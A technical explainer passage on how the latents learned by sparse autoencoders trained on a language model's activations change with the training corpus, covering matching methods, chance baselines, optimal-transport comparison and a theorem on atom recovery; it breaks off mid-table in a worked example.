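# How the contents of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary change with its training text

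## What a sparse dictionary is and where its training text enters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds that activity using only a few of its thousands or millions of components at a time. Researchers then look up the passages of text on which a component is most active and label the component, with labels such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" or "legal terms and court cases". They often treat the full set of labelled components as a catalogue of the language model's concepts.

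An SAE's dictionary depends on both the model and the text chosen by whoever trains the SAE. They run the text through the model, and the SAE learns only from the activations that the text produces. Two teams that study the same model with different text can therefore end up with different dictionaries.

### Activation vectors and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that many SAE researchers use as a test case, the vector has 768 entries. The vector depends on the preceding text as well as the token, so "bank" has different vectors in passages about rivers and loans.

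An activation site is the layer and component of the model that the vectors come from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe three options: the residual stream (a running total that each layer adds its output to and passes on), the attention sublayer, and the MLP sublayer (a block of ordinary neurons). In the standard setup, each SAE is trained on vectors from a single site. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

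Interpreting such a vector one entry at a time tends to fail, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. A model can represent more than 768 things by using directions that overlap slightly, provided that few of those things are present at once, since otherwise the overlaps interfere. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction that mixes many entries, and there is little reason for that direction to line up with any one of them.

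For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a direction that is active mostly on apostrophes, while the single entry of the residual stream that best tracks apostrophes represents different information at different strengths. Superposition is still a hypothesis, but it explains why researchers look for directions, and for more of them than the vector has entries.

### The equations

Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ entries. The baseline SAE in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

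$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

The encoder subtracts an offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ from the vector, scores the result against $n$ stored patterns (the rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$), and uses the ReLU function to set negative scores to zero. This gives a list $z$ of $n$ activation strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength $z_i$ by a fixed vector $d_i$ and sums the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

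Each of the $n$ units is a latent. Its encoder row and bias determine when it fires, and its decoder direction $d_i$ is the vector it contributes when it does. The dictionary is the full set of latents, and its width is $n$. Many papers use "feature" for both a latent and whatever the model itself represents. It is safer to use separate terms for these, and to reserve "concept" for a property of text that someone can define without any SAE, for instance with labelled examples.

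Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$. With a wide dictionary and no further constraint that would be easy and uninformative, so the objective also has to limit how many latents fire. The older method adds a penalty on the total activation:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents, but the penalty also shrinks all the activations towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with TopK, a rule from Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. L0 equals $k$ in a TopK SAE, but with the penalty it has to be measured after training.

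Researchers choose an SAE's width, which is its number of latents. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the width from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million SAE were "dead", which Templeton and colleagues define as never active over a sample of ten million tokens. This definition depends on the sample of text, so a latent that is dead on one sample could in principle fire on another.

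### The corpus as part of the objective

To train an SAE, one first freezes the language model, so that its weights no longer change. One then runs the training corpus through it, records the activation vector of each token at the chosen site, and trains the SAE on the recorded vectors. The corpus does not appear in the equations above because they describe a single vector. It appears once the loss covers the whole training set. Templeton and colleagues write their loss as an expectation over $x$, and an expectation needs a distribution, which the text supplies. For a TopK SAE and a corpus $C$ of $N$ tokens:

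$$\mathcal{L}(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in C} \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2$$

One can regroup the sum by subject. If $p_g$ is the share of tokens from domain $g$ and $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average error on that domain, then

$$\mathcal{L}(C) = \sum_g p_g\, \mathcal{L}_g$$

A different corpus means different weights $p_g$, and so a different function to minimise, even though the model, the site and the SAE's architecture are all the same. (The $\mathcal{L}_g$ change too if, say, the legal text in one corpus is of another kind than in the other.)

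In the widely used corpus described in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), court opinions make up 6.1% of the text and film and television subtitles 1.6%. As an idealised example, suppose that an SAE trained on this corpus has room for one more latent. A legal latent would cut the squared error by 1 unit on every token of a court opinion, and a subtitle latent would do the same on every token of a subtitle. The legal latent would lower the average error by about 0.061 and the subtitle latent by 0.016, so the legal latent is the better choice under the training objective. Without the court opinions, the legal latent would not lower the average error at all, although the model would represent legal language exactly as before.

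Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues measure importance in a way that has the same property. They approximate a latent's effect on the error by its expected squared activation. This expectation is taken over the corpus, so a latent that fires a tenth as often at the same strength has a tenth of the importance.

The dictionary depends on which features occur together in the training text, as well as how often each occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the activation dataset, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An SAE trained only on Python would therefore have no reliable way to separate "this is code" from "this is Python", however distinct the two are inside the model. The corpus also affects initialisation and scaling. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues initialise $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$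 at the geometric median of a sample of the training vectors, and Templeton and colleagues rescale all activations using their average squared length over the chosen text.

The model maps each text to vectors, and the choice of corpus does not change that mapping. The corpus determines which vectors enter the average, how often, and alongside which others.

### The SAE's corpus and the model's pretraining data

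The SAE's training corpus serves a different purpose from the pretraining data, the text from which the model itself learned. The pretraining data shaped the model's weights, and so the vector it produces for any given passage. The SAE's corpus is used later, does not change those weights, and is usually much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues trained the dictionaries for one of their experiments on the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, about 7 million activation vectors. Pythia, the open model family they studied, also learned from the Pile, but from far more of it. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives 300 billion tokens for the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

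Pythia and an SAE trained on it with the Pile learn from the same source of text, but often the model's source and the SAE's differ. Gao, Biderman and colleagues state that GPT-2 was not trained on the Pile, so an SAE trained on GPT-2 with the Pile is trained on a mixture of text that GPT-2 did not learn from. Outsiders cannot match GPT-2's training text exactly because, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI never released WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2.

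Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on text "similar to parts of" the pretraining data. This training data contained no images and none of the chat-formatted dialogue on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. Some latents still responded to images of the things they tracked in text, and one that fires on dialogue and assistants was robustly active on chat prompts. Templeton and colleagues take it as an encouraging sign that a latent can respond to input quite unlike its training text. This is weaker evidence about the contents of the dictionary, because an SAE trained on chat transcripts might have devoted more latents, or different ones, to the assistant's behaviour. Their experiments did not include such an SAE.

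### Corpora that recur in the experiments

Five bodies of text come up again and again:

- The Pile is 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up 18% of it, biomedical papers, abstracts and grant summaries together another 18%, and code from GitHub 8%. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it the standard dataset for training SAEs, and uses a version without the copyrighted parts.
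- OpenWebText is an open replication of WebText by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *OpenWebText*. It consists of English web pages linked from Reddit, 38 GB of them according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021).
- RedPajama exists in two versions. The first is an attempt by Weber and colleagues to reproduce the training data of Meta's original LLaMA model, with 1.2 trillion tokens in seven parts, of which general web pages account for 87%. The second contains only web pages, in five languages.
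- TinyStories is a set of short children's stories. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write them using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands.
- LMSYS-Chat-1M holds one million conversations between the public and 25 chat models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected them between April and August 2023 and found that most questions in an English sample concerned coding and software. Replies are on average three times as long as prompts, so about three quarters of the text is the output of other language models.

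Swapping one of these datasets for another can change the training text slightly or drastically. OpenWebText and the second RedPajama are both web text, though the RedPajama text is mostly unfiltered. Switching from the Pile to TinyStories removes practically all the code, case law and medicine.

### The question and three ways to measure an answer

Suppose one SAE is trained on corpus A and another on corpus B, with the same model, activation site, SAE architecture, width, sparsity, number of training tokens and optimiser settings. How do the two dictionaries differ?

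The conditions are strict because looser comparisons are hard to interpret. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) prints sample concepts from dictionaries trained on three kinds of text. The list from news headlines includes protests, climate change and Hollywood. The list from congressional speeches includes the national debt, postal reform and North Dakota, and the list from a general corpus includes rabbits, the symptoms of meningitis and the Byzantine Empire. The lists differ, but the text may not be the only cause, because the general-corpus concepts come from a separate project that used a related architecture called a transcoder. A handful of examples also cannot show how much the full dictionaries have in common.

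The training loss doesn't show whether two dictionaries have similar contents either, because dictionaries about quite different things can have nearly equal errors. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports results from one TopK recipe on two sets of research abstracts, using text embeddings (one vector per abstract) instead of activations from a language model's layer. At a width of 6,144 with 16 active latents, the normalised error was 0.213 for astronomy and 0.209 for computer science. Researchers therefore have to compare the latents themselves, which they do in three main ways.

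Matching measures how much of one dictionary reappears in the other by pairing latents that are similar under a stated rule. The result, called the matched share, is hard to interpret without knowing how well two SAEs match when they are trained on the same corpus and differ only in their random starting weights. Coverage measures which concepts from a fixed list each dictionary represents. Domain share measures how a dictionary divides its latents among subjects such as code, medicine or law. Two dictionaries can agree on one of these measures and differ on another. For example, both could contain a latent for every concept on a list but differ greatly in how many latents they devote to medicine.

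How a dictionary's contents change with its training text affects what a feature catalogue can tell us about the model. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs partly as a tool for finding out what is in a body of text, and they note that the learned concepts describe the data distribution. Other researchers use essentially the same procedure to find out what is in a model. If a tenth of a dictionary's latents concern programming, that might reflect how the model organises its knowledge or how much code was in the SAE's training text, and the catalogue alone does not show which.

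Missing entries are a more practical problem. An auditor who searches a dictionary for deception or biological weapons and finds no latent might conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept, when the corpus may just have contained too little relevant text. Templeton and colleagues describe their own set of latents as incomplete, but hope that a dictionary will catch specific instances of dangerous behaviour as long as its training text includes abstract discussion of safety concerns. One can test this by changing the corpus while keeping the model fixed.

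## How latents in two dictionaries are matched

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary. Shuffling them, along with their encoder rows and decoder directions, leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so latent 512 in one dictionary has no special connection with latent 512 in another. Estimating how much two dictionaries share requires a measure of similarity between latents and a rule for choosing pairs from millions of similarity scores. Different rules can produce very different estimates from the same data.

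### Decoder cosine and three matching rules

Two SAEs trained at the same site in the same model have decoder directions in the same space. Decoder cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of these directions:

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k) = \frac{d_j \cdot d'_k}{\lVert d_j \rVert\, \lVert d'_k \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions equals 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The calculation uses only the SAEs' weights, so it requires no text.

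Suppose that dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosines, and that a pair needs a cosine of at least 0.7 to count as a match:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

- Nearest counterpart: each latent in A takes the most similar latent in B, even if another latent has already taken it. A1 and A2 both take B1 and pass the threshold, while A3 fails with 0.3. A's matched share is 2/3.
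- One-to-one assignment: the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity in which no latent appears twice. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.4. Only the pair A1–B1 passes the threshold, so the share is 1/3.
- Exclusive matching: a pair counts only if it passes the threshold and neither latent has a rival counterpart that also passes. B1 has two candidates, A1 and A2, so no pair counts and the share is 0.

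The results do not always fall in this order, because the Hungarian algorithm maximises total similarity and can break up a good pair to improve a bad one. For example, if each dictionary has two latents and the similarity matrix has rows (0.9, 0.69) and (0.69, 0.1), the algorithm selects the two pairs at 0.69, which total 1.38, over the pairs at 0.9 and 0.1, which total 1.0. Neither selected pair reaches the 0.7 threshold, so the share of matched latents is 0, although the other two rules each find one match. Setting every similarity below the threshold to zero before running the algorithm avoids this.

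Matching each latent to its nearest counterpart and matching latents one-to-one can give closely similar results on real dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP sublayer of Pythia-160M from different random seeds, and found that the share of latents matched was essentially the same under both rules. However, these SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order, and the results could differ more between SAEs trained on different corpora. For example, a code-heavy corpus might give one dictionary ten closely related programming latents where the other has one. All ten could then have that one as their nearest counterpart, but one-to-one matching could pair it with only one of them.

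### Thresholds and unequal widths

Two latents matched at a cosine of 0.7 can still add noticeably different vectors to the reconstruction, because their decoder directions are about 46 degrees apart and only half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions, and call a latent shared only if both runs match it to the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7.

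Paulo and Belrose's data give some support for a cut-off near 0.7, because the cosines of the matched pairs form a high cluster and a low one. In one pair with a similarity of 0.75, both latents respond to percent signs. In another, at 0.44, one latent responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. They selected these examples partly for how well the explanations fit, so the examples don't show how often a cut-off of 0.7 misclassifies a pair. Where the cosines don't form two clear clusters, a small change in the threshold could change the matched share substantially, and the full distribution is more informative than the share alone.

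The matched share also depends on which dictionary one starts from. In the three-latent example, the nearest-counterpart share is 2/3 for A but 1/3 for B, since only B1 has a counterpart above 0.7. The difference is larger when the dictionaries have different widths. If A has 1,000 latents and B has 4,000, a one-to-one rule can match all of A but at most a quarter of B. The nearest-counterpart rule has no such limit, but it gives each latent in A four times as many candidates as each latent in B.

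When two dictionaries differ in width, the share of latents with a match can depend heavily on which dictionary it is measured from. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many widths on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the latents at width 4,096 had matches in every wider dictionary up to 131,072. Even if each of those latents matched a different latent in the widest dictionary, the pairs would cover only about 2% of that dictionary. The simplest solution when comparing corpora is to use equal widths. If the widths differ, the comparison should report the share in both directions.

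### The chance level

Some similarity arises by accident, because a latent with thousands of candidates will find one that points roughly its way. For directions spread evenly over the space, one can calculate how much. The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for $d = 768$. The largest of $n$ such values lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean:

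$$s_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 12{,}288}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

This slightly overstates the average, which is nearer 0.14. The number of candidates has little effect, since the formula gives only 0.18 even with 131,072 of them. A cosine of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from the mean, so random directions would almost never produce one.

Real activations are far from evenly spread, though. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, reports that at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the variance along the strongest direction is about 380 times the average. Since there are 768 directions in total, that one direction holds about half of all the variance. Training an SAE on such data favors latents that lie along high-variance directions, so unrelated latents may share a large component. If 12,288 random directions all lay within 50 of the 768 dimensions, the best accidental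 match would rise from about 0.15 to roughly 0.5.

The formula is therefore a lower limit, and a careful comparison needs an empirical null, meaning the best cosines that the same matching rule finds between directions that are known to be unrelated but have a realistic spread. This null can be built by drawing random vectors with the same covariance as the real decoder directions, matching them to the dictionary, and recording the best cosines.

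Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give a quick check for crowding that needs only the decoder. They show that the mean squared cosine between distinct latents has a minimum, about 0.0012 for 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, and that a dictionary well above this minimum has crowded directions. They also use the mean squared cosine to derive an upper bound on how many pairs can exceed a given cosine, but the bound is loose, allowing each latent an average of about 31 partners with cosine above 0.7 even in a perfectly spread dictionary of this size.

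The empirical null is the share of latents expected to match between unrelated dictionaries. A share measured across corpora should be compared with both this null and the seed baseline, which is the share for two SAEs trained on the same corpus.

### A claim that random dictionaries match almost perfectly

Yang rejects decoder matching. His paper follows SAE latents through training, and in an appendix he argues that decoder cosines are uninformative because they are close to 1 throughout. One of his two explanations is that when a dictionary has many more latents than dimensions, two sets of random unit vectors can be paired almost perfectly, since each vector has a close match among the many candidates.

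The chance calculation contradicts this. Yang's SAE has 2,048 latents in 768 dimensions, for which the formula gives a best match of about 0.14. Reaching 0.9 by chance would take more than $10^{100}$ candidates. Yang reports no measurement on two independent random sets, but Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) report a similar test in *Beyond SAEs*. They generated artificial activations from a known dictionary of random directions in 768 dimensions and tested how well different SAEs recovered it. With about 12,000 directions, a TopK SAE failed almost completely, and its cosine with the true directions after Hungarian matching was 0.18, near the chance level.

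Yang reports a cosine of 0.895 between a trained dictionary and its own random initialization, so the decoder directions moved only about 26 degrees on average during training. His other explanation, that each update changes the directions only slightly, fits that small movement much better. But the latents' firing patterns changed a great deal. In the same SAE, the matched similarity between initial and final activations over 50,000 tokens was only 0.13.

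In experiments that swap the corpus, latents can match solely because both SAEs started from the same weights. Suppose that a latent's direction in each SAE ends at a cosine of 0.895 with their shared starting direction, and that the two changes are unrelated. The cosine between the two final directions would then be about $0.895^2 = 0.80$, which is above the usual threshold for a match.

Two SAEs being compared may have started from the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They expect that this affected an earlier study that matched latents between adjacent layers. In a corpus comparison, the two SAEs trained on different text should have independent initial weights, and so should the two used for the seed baseline.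 If only the cross-corpus pair shares initial weights, this can hide some or all of the corpus's effect.

### Comparing when latents fire

Activation similarity compares the occasions on which two latents fire, and how strongly. Suvorikova and colleagues define it as a cosine between firing patterns. With $h_j(t)$ for the strength of latent $j$ on token $t$ of some evaluation text, it is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_t h_j(t)\, h_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t h_j(t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t h_k(t)^2}}$$

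The cosine similarity between two latents' activations is 1 if their strengths are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together. In the theory of atomic features, Peng and colleagues use a simpler measure, the F1 score, which ignores strength. It is high only if each latent fires on most of the inputs where the other does.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when an SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. Both halves of the proof are short constructions:

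- Suppose every activation vector is a multiple $z$ of one direction $g$. One latent handles the cases where $z$ is at most 2 and another the cases where it is larger, and both have decoder direction $g$. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0.
- Suppose every activation vector is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. One latent writes $g_1$ and the other $g_2$, both with strength $z$. Their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder cosine is 0.

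The proof shows only that such cases are possible, and Choi and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds of measure usually move together. In their synthetic experiments, the decoder cosine and the correlation between activation strengths put eight combinations of SAE type and width in the same order, except for the top two, whose decoder scores differ by 0.001. On real vision and language models, their proposed method is more consistent between seeds than the average of six existing SAE designs, by 17.6% for decoders and 35.9% for activation strengths. However, they compute the activation measure on pairs already chosen by the decoder matching, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two separate matchings would give.

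Activation similarity also has a chance level. If two unrelated latents each fire at constant strength on a random share $p$ of tokens, their expected similarity is exactly $p$, so dictionaries with many active latents look more alike. Yang found an initial matched similarity of 0.68 in an SAE with about half its latents active on each token, compared with 0.13 in the sparser one. He also warns against circular comparisons. When he matched latents by their activations and then compared a property calculated from those activations (how consistently each latent fires on one part of speech), he found a correlation of about 0.30 even at random initialisation. A corpus comparison would be similarly circular if it matched latents by when they fire and then presented the matched pairs' agreement on subject matter as a finding.

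The value of $\rho_{\mathrm{act}}$ also depends on the text used to compute it, which is a difficulty when the two SAEs were trained on different corpora. Suppose one latent fires at constant strength on all code and another fires at constant strength only on Python. If a fraction $q$ of the code in the evaluation text is Python, their similarity is $\sqrt{q}$. This is 0.95 when 90% of the code is Python and 0.32 when 10% is. On text without any code, the similarity is undefined because neither latent fires. Neither training corpus is a neutral choice of evaluation text, and a mixture still requires choosing the proportions. It is better to report the similarity separately on held-out text from each corpus and on a third source, so that readers can see how much it varies.

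### Comparing effects on the model's output

Two latents could also count as the same if removing them changes the model's output in the same way. To measure this causal similarity, one subtracts each latent's contribution $h_j d_j$ from the activation vector separately, runs the rest of the model, and records the change in the output. The similarity of two latents is the cosine between the output changes they cause, taken over a whole body of text as in $\rho_{\mathrm{act}}$.

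Suvorikova and colleagues show how causal similarity relates to the other measures. If the latents' contributions are small and the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map $J$, causal similarity is the product of activation similarity and the cosine between $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$, the decoder directions after $J$ maps them to the output. Latents that never fire together therefore have no causal similarity, however well their decoders align. $J$ can also change the angles between directions, so two latents with nearly parallel decoder directions can push the output in opposite directions if the later layers remove the component they share.

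Of these measures, causal similarity most closely reflects what the model does with a latent. It still depends on the choice of evaluation text, because the output changes have to be measured on particular passages.

### Matching by optimal transport

A matched share treats every latent as either matched or not, and gives a latent that rarely fires the same weight as one that fires constantly. Suvorikova and colleagues replace the pairs with a transport plan, which divides each latent's weight among counterparts in the other dictionary. It works as follows:

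1. Scale the decoder directions to length 1 and give each latent a weight equal to its energy, which is the average of its squared strength over the text. Divide by the total so that the weights in each dictionary sum to 1. Call them $a_j$ for dictionary A and $b_k$ for B.
2. Give each pair a cost $c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k))$. It is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that never fire together.
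3. Find a table $P$ whose entry $P_{jk}$ is the weight moved from latent $j$ to latent $k$. Each row must sum to $a_j$ and each column to $b_k$. Among all such tables, choose the one that minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, a \otimes b)$$

4. Add up $c_{jk} P_{jk}$ over all pairs to get the total discrepancy between the dictionaries. The same sum restricted to one latent gives its contribution, and $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the fraction of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$.

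The KL term penalises plans for differing from one that spreads each latent over the whole of the other dictionary in proportion to that dictionary's weights. It makes the solution unique and fast to compute, and $\varepsilon$ controls its strength. Without the KL term, if the dictionaries have equal widths and all latents have equal weights, an optimal plan is a one-to-one assignment. The constraint on column sums prevents all of A's latents from matching to the same latent in B, which can happen under the nearest-counterpart rule.

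The fractions show partial overlap that a yes-or-no match would hide. In their experiments, for example, two SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M, a small model of children's stories, each have a latent that responds most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sends almost 99% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this covers only 55% of the second latent's weight, which is larger. The rest of the second latent's weight is matched to other latents in the first SAE.

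The total discrepancy can be positive even for identical dictionaries, because the KL term spreads weight even when an SAE is compared with itself. Energy depends on the evaluation text, so changing the text alters the weights as well as the costs. Weak latents still affect the total despite the energy-weighting. In six combinations of model and width, the group of weak latents that held only about 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the discrepancy between seeds, while the strongest latents, which held half the energy, accounted for 16–29%.

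### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries can also divide the same information differently. In splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one. Suppose that A has one latent for code, and B has a latent for Python with 80% of the energy and one for Java with 20%, all with the same decoder direction. Exclusive matching finds no match, and one-to-one assignment leaves one of B's latents an orphan. Each of B's latents has an activation similarity to the code latent equal to the square root of its share, 0.89 for Python and 0.45 for Java, so a threshold of 0.7 would also miss Java. The transport plan sends 80% of the code latent to Python and 20% to Java. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the plan recovers the children's shares when the parent and its children are considered in isolation.

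Absorption affects general latents that overlap with specific ones. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may fail to fire on "lion" because the dictionary also has a latent for that token. The "lion" latent then also encodes the first letter. Training an SAE with a penalty on total activation encourages this. If both features have strength 1 and point at right angles, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2, while one combined latent gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

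Such a change can turn a matched latent into an orphan. Suppose dictionary A keeps the two features apart, B has absorbed the general feature into its lion latent, and the general feature is $c$ times as strong as the specific one. The decoder cosine between the two lion latents is then $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. Once $c$ exceeds 1.02, the cosine falls below 0.7, and the lion latent in A loses its match although both dictionaries can detect lions. In an idealised model of this case, the transport plan sends a fraction $\varphi$ of the general latent to the combined one, where $\varphi$ is the share of the general latent's energy that has been absorbed.

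Since $\varphi$ depends on how often the features occur together, a corpus with more lions would have a larger $\varphi$. Dictionaries trained on two corpora could therefore have a low matched share because they divide the same concepts differently, even if neither has lost a concept. The transport plan can help distinguish this from a real absence, but only approximately. The exact results hold for isolated groups of latents and, for absorption, as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. In a full dictionary, all the latents compete for the same weight. Suvorikova and colleagues also construct an example in which causal costs reverse the plan for absorption.

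### Confidence intervals

Every quantity in the transport plan is an estimate from a finite sample of documents, and the same documents determine both the weights and the costs. Suvorikova and colleagues account for this by calculating how much each document shifts the result. The variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$ of these shifts over $N$ documents gives an approximate 95% interval for a transported fraction $\theta$:

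$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\, \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

They derive intervals for the total cost in the same way. They also offer a second method, which resamples whole documents many times and recomputes the plan each time. In a synthetic test, the resampling intervals contained the true value 94.5–95.5% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Coverage fell well below 95% when a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimate. This is a concern for corpus comparisons because the latents of most interest may fire only on a small amount of specialised text.

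The intervals account for the choice of documents but not for the variation from retraining the SAEs with new seeds, which can be larger. On TinyStories-1M, the average cost between SAEs was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. The interval for the difference was 0.023 to 0.030 when it accounted only for the choice of documents, and 0.016 to 0.037 when it reflected variation between the five seeds. In three larger models with ten seeds each, the intervals for this difference included zero.

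All of these experiments compare SAEs trained on identical data, varying the random seed and the evaluation text. Suvorikova and colleagues thus provide a method for comparing dictionaries from different corpora and some evidence that the evaluation text can affect the result, but they do not measure how much the training corpus changes a dictionary.

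## What theory predicts will stay and what will change

A low matched share between dictionaries trained on two corpora could have two explanations. Each SAE may have found a different part of one fixed set of directions inside the model, or there may be no such set and each SAE divided up the activations in its own way. Peng and colleagues assume a fixed set exists and derive how much two dictionaries must then share.

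### Atoms and the recovery principle

The assumption is that every activation vector is a sum of a few fixed directions, called atoms:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector for input $x$, $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$, and $z_i(x) \geq 0$ is its strength. The number of atoms, $M$, may be far larger than the dimension of the space, but at most $K$ atoms are active on any one input. The atoms belong to the model and do not change with the corpus.

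Peng and colleagues also assume the lower restricted isometry property, which means that no combination of up to $2K$ atoms, with positive or negative weights, comes close to cancelling out. If two different sets of $K$ atoms could produce the same vector, subtracting one sum from the other would give such a cancellation. The condition therefore ensures that each vector breaks down into atoms in only one way.

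The prevalence $p_i$ of an atom is the share of inputs on which it is active. Rank the atoms from most to least common, and write $p_{(j)}$ for the prevalence of the atom at rank $j$. The tail mass is the summed prevalence of everything beyond the $m$ most common:

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

This is also the average number of active atoms per input that a dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms would miss. The recovery principle concerns a dictionary of width $m$ that uses at most $K$ latents per input and whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary recovers every atom for which

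$$p_i \geq C\, T(m)$$

An atom counts as recovered if one latent points in almost the same direction and one latent fires on almost the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on $K$, the required accuracy of recovery and properties of the data, but not on $m$ or $M$.

The theorem requires the corpus to be "regular", which means three things:

- Exactly $K$ atoms are active on each input.
- No atom implies another. For any two atoms, the second is absent on at least some fixed fraction $\rho$ of the inputs where the first is active.
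- The strengths of the active atoms lie between 0 and 1, and their joint density has fixed upper and lower limits, so all combinations of strengths occur and none is too common.

The ranking uses frequency alone because of the condition on strengths. In real activations, a rare atom with very large strengths could reduce the error more than a common but weak one.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof has four steps:

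1. A dictionary made of the $m$ most common atoms has an average error of at most $K\,T(m)$. The trained dictionary is within a constant factor of the best, so its error is small too whenever the tail mass is small.
2. Group the inputs by which $K$ atoms are active. Since the average error is small, groups with a large error can account for only a small share of inputs. Set these aside.
3. In each remaining group, the $K$ atoms span a flat $K$-dimensional space, and some set of $K$ latents must span nearly the same space. This is the hard part, because the SAE could in principle use many sets of latents, each for a small region. The condition against cancellation prevents the active latents from changing too freely between nearby vectors, so there is a region where a single set does all the work. Two flat spaces that nearly coincide in one region nearly coincide everywhere.
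4. Take all the remaining groups that contain atom $i$. No other atom always accompanies it, so $i$ is the only atom they have in common. The matching sets of latents then have exactly one latent in common, and it must point nearly along $a_i$.

Peng and colleagues used AI tools to prove the final versions of their theorems and have published formal verifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

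### A worked example with two corpora

The atoms that satisfy the condition on a corpus are its guaranteed prefix. If two SAEs have the same width and each is trained on a regular corpus, at least as many of their latents can be matched one-to-one as there are atoms shared by both prefixes. To guarantee a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 between two matched latents, each latent has to lie within about 23 degrees of their shared atom (a cosine of 0.92), because the two latents' deviations from the atom can add up.

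As an idealised example, suppose that a model has eight atoms, that two are active on each input, and that $C = 2$. Corpus A is news and corpus B is a programming forum, with these prevalences:

| Atom | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Dates | 0.56 | 0.18 |
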